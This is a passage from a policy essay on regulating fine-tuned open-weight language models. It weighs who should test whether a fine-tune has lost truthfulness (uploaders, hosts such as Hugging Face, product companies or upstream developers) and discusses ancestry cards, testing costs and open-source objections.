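The FDA can inspect a medical device's registered manufacturer and, if necessary, take it to court, but a national regulator would have no practical way to reach many developers of open-weight models. Among models created in the year to August 2025, those made by individual users with no stated affiliation accounted for 33.8% of downloads, and those made by groups that exist mainly online or across borders for another 23.8%. Longpre and colleagues didn't assign either category to a country. Organisations in many countries made the rest, led by China with 17.1% of downloads and the United States with 15.8%.

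No one can recall the downloaded copies of an open-weight model or consult logs of their outputs. Even Hugging Face may not know how many people use a model. Lambert and Brand point out that a company may download a model once and store it on its own servers, so a service with a million users can count as one download. Other websites also host the same models.

Fine-tuning through a company's interface avoids most of these problems. The company has both models on its servers, knows who the customer is and can refuse to activate a version that fails. OpenAI already checks new fine-tunes against its usage policies before activating them. Asking both models 2,600 questions on factuality and 2,600 on honesty would cost about $130 in computing at the rates used earlier, and the customer would never see the questions. But the company has a financial interest in models passing, so an independent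 laboratory could write the questions and check a sample of the answers.

Such a rule could also push some customers towards open weights, where nobody would run the check.

### Regulate fine-tuners, upstream developers or neither

Williams and colleagues set out three approaches for governments. One is to regulate fine-tuners directly, which would let a regulator act against the person who made a harmful change and give well-meaning fine-tuners rules to follow. Even a simple requirement to register would help the regulator identify them. But the regulator would have a huge and varied group to supervise, and fine-tuners may know too little about the original model to find its problems.

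Governments could instead make upstream developers responsible for limiting the risks of modification. They could require these developers to test what happens when others fine-tune their models, monitor training on their own servers and restrict what customers may change. There are few such developers, and they are well funded. However, many of these measures are impractical once the weights are public, and a developer that feared punishment for other people's changes might forbid fine-tuning altogether.

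The least intrusive approach is to clarify liability law and publish voluntary guidance. Guidance needs no new legislation, and a court could use it to decide whether a fine-tuner took reasonable care. But it would probably have little effect on people who don't read it or can't afford to follow it.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance now and rules for upstream developers, with direct duties for some fine-tuners if harm from modified models becomes common enough. As sketched, those duties would apply only if the original model is already regulated and the fine-tuner either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think the risk could be unacceptable. The diabetes company would probably not be covered, since it only wanted a kinder tone and had no reason to suspect a problem. The duties are designed for dangers such as help with biological weapons,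 where a fine-tuner often knows what it is removing. Loss of truthfulness is usually an accident, so a rule that depends on what the fine-tuner suspects would miss most of it.

Fine-tuning has also been compared with changes to drugs and aircraft. In the US, the maker of a generic drug must show that the drug has the same active ingredient, form and strength as the original. Fine-tuning is different because its purpose is to change the product. European rules for altering an approved medicine are a closer comparison. The company must notify the regulator of a minor change but needs approval for one that could affect safety or effectiveness.

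The aircraft comparison fits best. A company that wants to add fuel-saving winglets to another manufacturer's aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate, which requires showing that the winglets are sound and that the whole aircraft still flies safely with them. A fine-tuner should likewise test more than the skill it trained, because fine-tuning often causes damage elsewhere. If the change to an aircraft is extensive enough, the authorities may treat the result as a new aircraft. A merge of unrelated models might similarly be treated as a new model.

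In both industries, though, the regulator has already approved the original. Williams and colleagues also mention EU food law, which requires a business to know who supplied each product and who bought it. An uploader could easily name the base model, but cannot know who receives the file when anyone can download it.

### Cards that record a model's ancestry

In August 2026 Chae and colleagues published a template for a proposed safety card for open-weight models. The developer names the base model and its exact version, says whether models were merged and how, and lists other models used to write or judge training data. DeepSeek's version of Qwen3 would have to disclose both of its sources. The template requires anyone who fine-tunes the model to update or replace the card with new evaluations, and recommends at least a spot check even if the change seems minor.

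The template includes a box to tick if the developer compared the model's safety with the base model's. This is close to a duty to show that the model is no worse, but a developer can tick the box after asking 20 questions, and a separate section for test scores, including truthfulness, is optional. Chae and colleagues put ancestry ahead of scores because they think nobody can understand a model's safety without knowing what shaped it. When checking for a loss of truthfulness, ancestry is mainly useful for identifying which model to compare against. The card would be much more useful if it also had spaces for the number of questions, the margin and the confidence interval.

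Chae and colleagues accept that developers may describe their own models too favorably, and suggest outside audits and checks by the host. They also want tools that automatically copy a model card's information into the new card when someone fine-tunes the model. Because cards shrink quickly from one generation to the next, such tools might achieve more than another request for developers to fill in a form.

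### Who should have to run the test?

The duty could fall on any of four parties.

| Party | What it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | Test the model before publishing it | Uploaders who are anonymous, abroad or unable to pay |
| Host, such as Hugging Face | Run both models on secret questions and display the result | Models on other websites or private servers |
| Company that sells a product | Test the product its customers use | Free models that people run themselves |
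| Upstream developer | Publish a test kit with the base model's scores | Fine-tuners who don't use it |

As worded, the duty to show that a fine-tuned model is no worse than its base falls first on the uploader, who made the change and knows the training data. For a hobbyist, it would make sense to require only the name and version of the base model. The host would still need to check that information, because an uploader could name a weaker model from the same family to make the comparison easier to pass.

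A host already has the weights of both models. It could refuse uploads that don't name a base model, and software could fill in some of the other missing details. Ajibode and colleagues' program predicts such details from the configuration file that comes with most language models, and it identified the type of model correctly 97.7% of the time. At $130 each, testing all 200 or so new Qwen derivatives each day would cost about $26,000 a day, or $9.5 million a year. The real cost could be higher, because the host would have to load each model onto suitable hardware. In 2025, only about 6% of models on Hugging Face were ready to run through its own service, according to Laufer and colleagues.

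The host could save about half of this by waiting until a model reached 200 downloads. It would then test some models only after people had downloaded them, which would weaken a check meant to come before release. But the untested models would make up only a small share of downloads, and the host could mark them as untested. If no people checked the grading, the results would be better suited to a warning label than to a ban.

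A company that sells a product is the easiest party to regulate. It has customers, a business address and usually logs, and it knows which prompt the model will run with. But as worded, the duty wouldn't require the diabetes company to test anything if it downloaded a hobbyist's medical fine-tune and used it unchanged, because the company didn't do the fine-tuning. The EU's liability directive handles this case better by exempting the hobbyist and making the company liable for defects in the model. The duty could likewise require whoever sells the product to have a test result, even if someone else did the training.

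Testing would be cheaper if upstream developers supplied a test kit. Williams and colleagues suggest in their guidance that upstream developers provide or recommend tests for modified models. Because so many people build on Qwen, one kit from Alibaba could serve most new derivatives. The kit would have to be public, so its questions would soon leak into training data, and it couldn't cover specialized subjects such as electricity bills or insulin. A company could still use it to find problems before paying for a test with secret questions.

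It would therefore make most sense to put the binding duty on companies that sell products and to have hosts run automatic checks on popular models. Hobbyists would only have to name their base model.

### Objections from open-source developers

Many people who publish fine-tuned models earn nothing from them, so even the $2,700 test would give them a reason to stop, while large companies would hardly notice the cost. Exempting models with fewer than 200 downloads would answer most of this objection. It would free more than half of all uploaders' models from the test, and those models account for 2.4% of downloads. Companies would still need the separate threshold suggested earlier, based on how many questions their product answers, because a company can serve a million customers from a single download.

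The duty as worded also worries researchers, because nobody could publish the weights of a model that fails the test, even one made to study failure. Betley and colleagues, for example, trained models on insecure code to study how they go wrong. In response to similar concerns, Chae and colleagues argue that clear rules protect researchers by setting out what they may do, and that disclosure is a small burden. This is a fair defence of a safety card, but a duty to pass a test goes further than disclosure. The regulator could let researchers publish a model that fails if they label it clearly, and forbid companies to build products on it without a new test.

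A third objection is that testing rules could concentrate power. The Open Source Initiative points out that open weights let people adopt a model without depending on its developer's products. But the developer's design decisions still become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model, and fine-tuning is one of the main ways to change them. If fine-tuning becomes expensive, more people will use the original model unchanged, and the few companies behind the most popular models will have more influence over what chatbots say. Automatic testing by the host would keep costs low for fine-tuners, but it would also give Hugging Face a good deal of power over which models people trust. Hugging Face should therefore publish its methods and let uploaders challenge a result.
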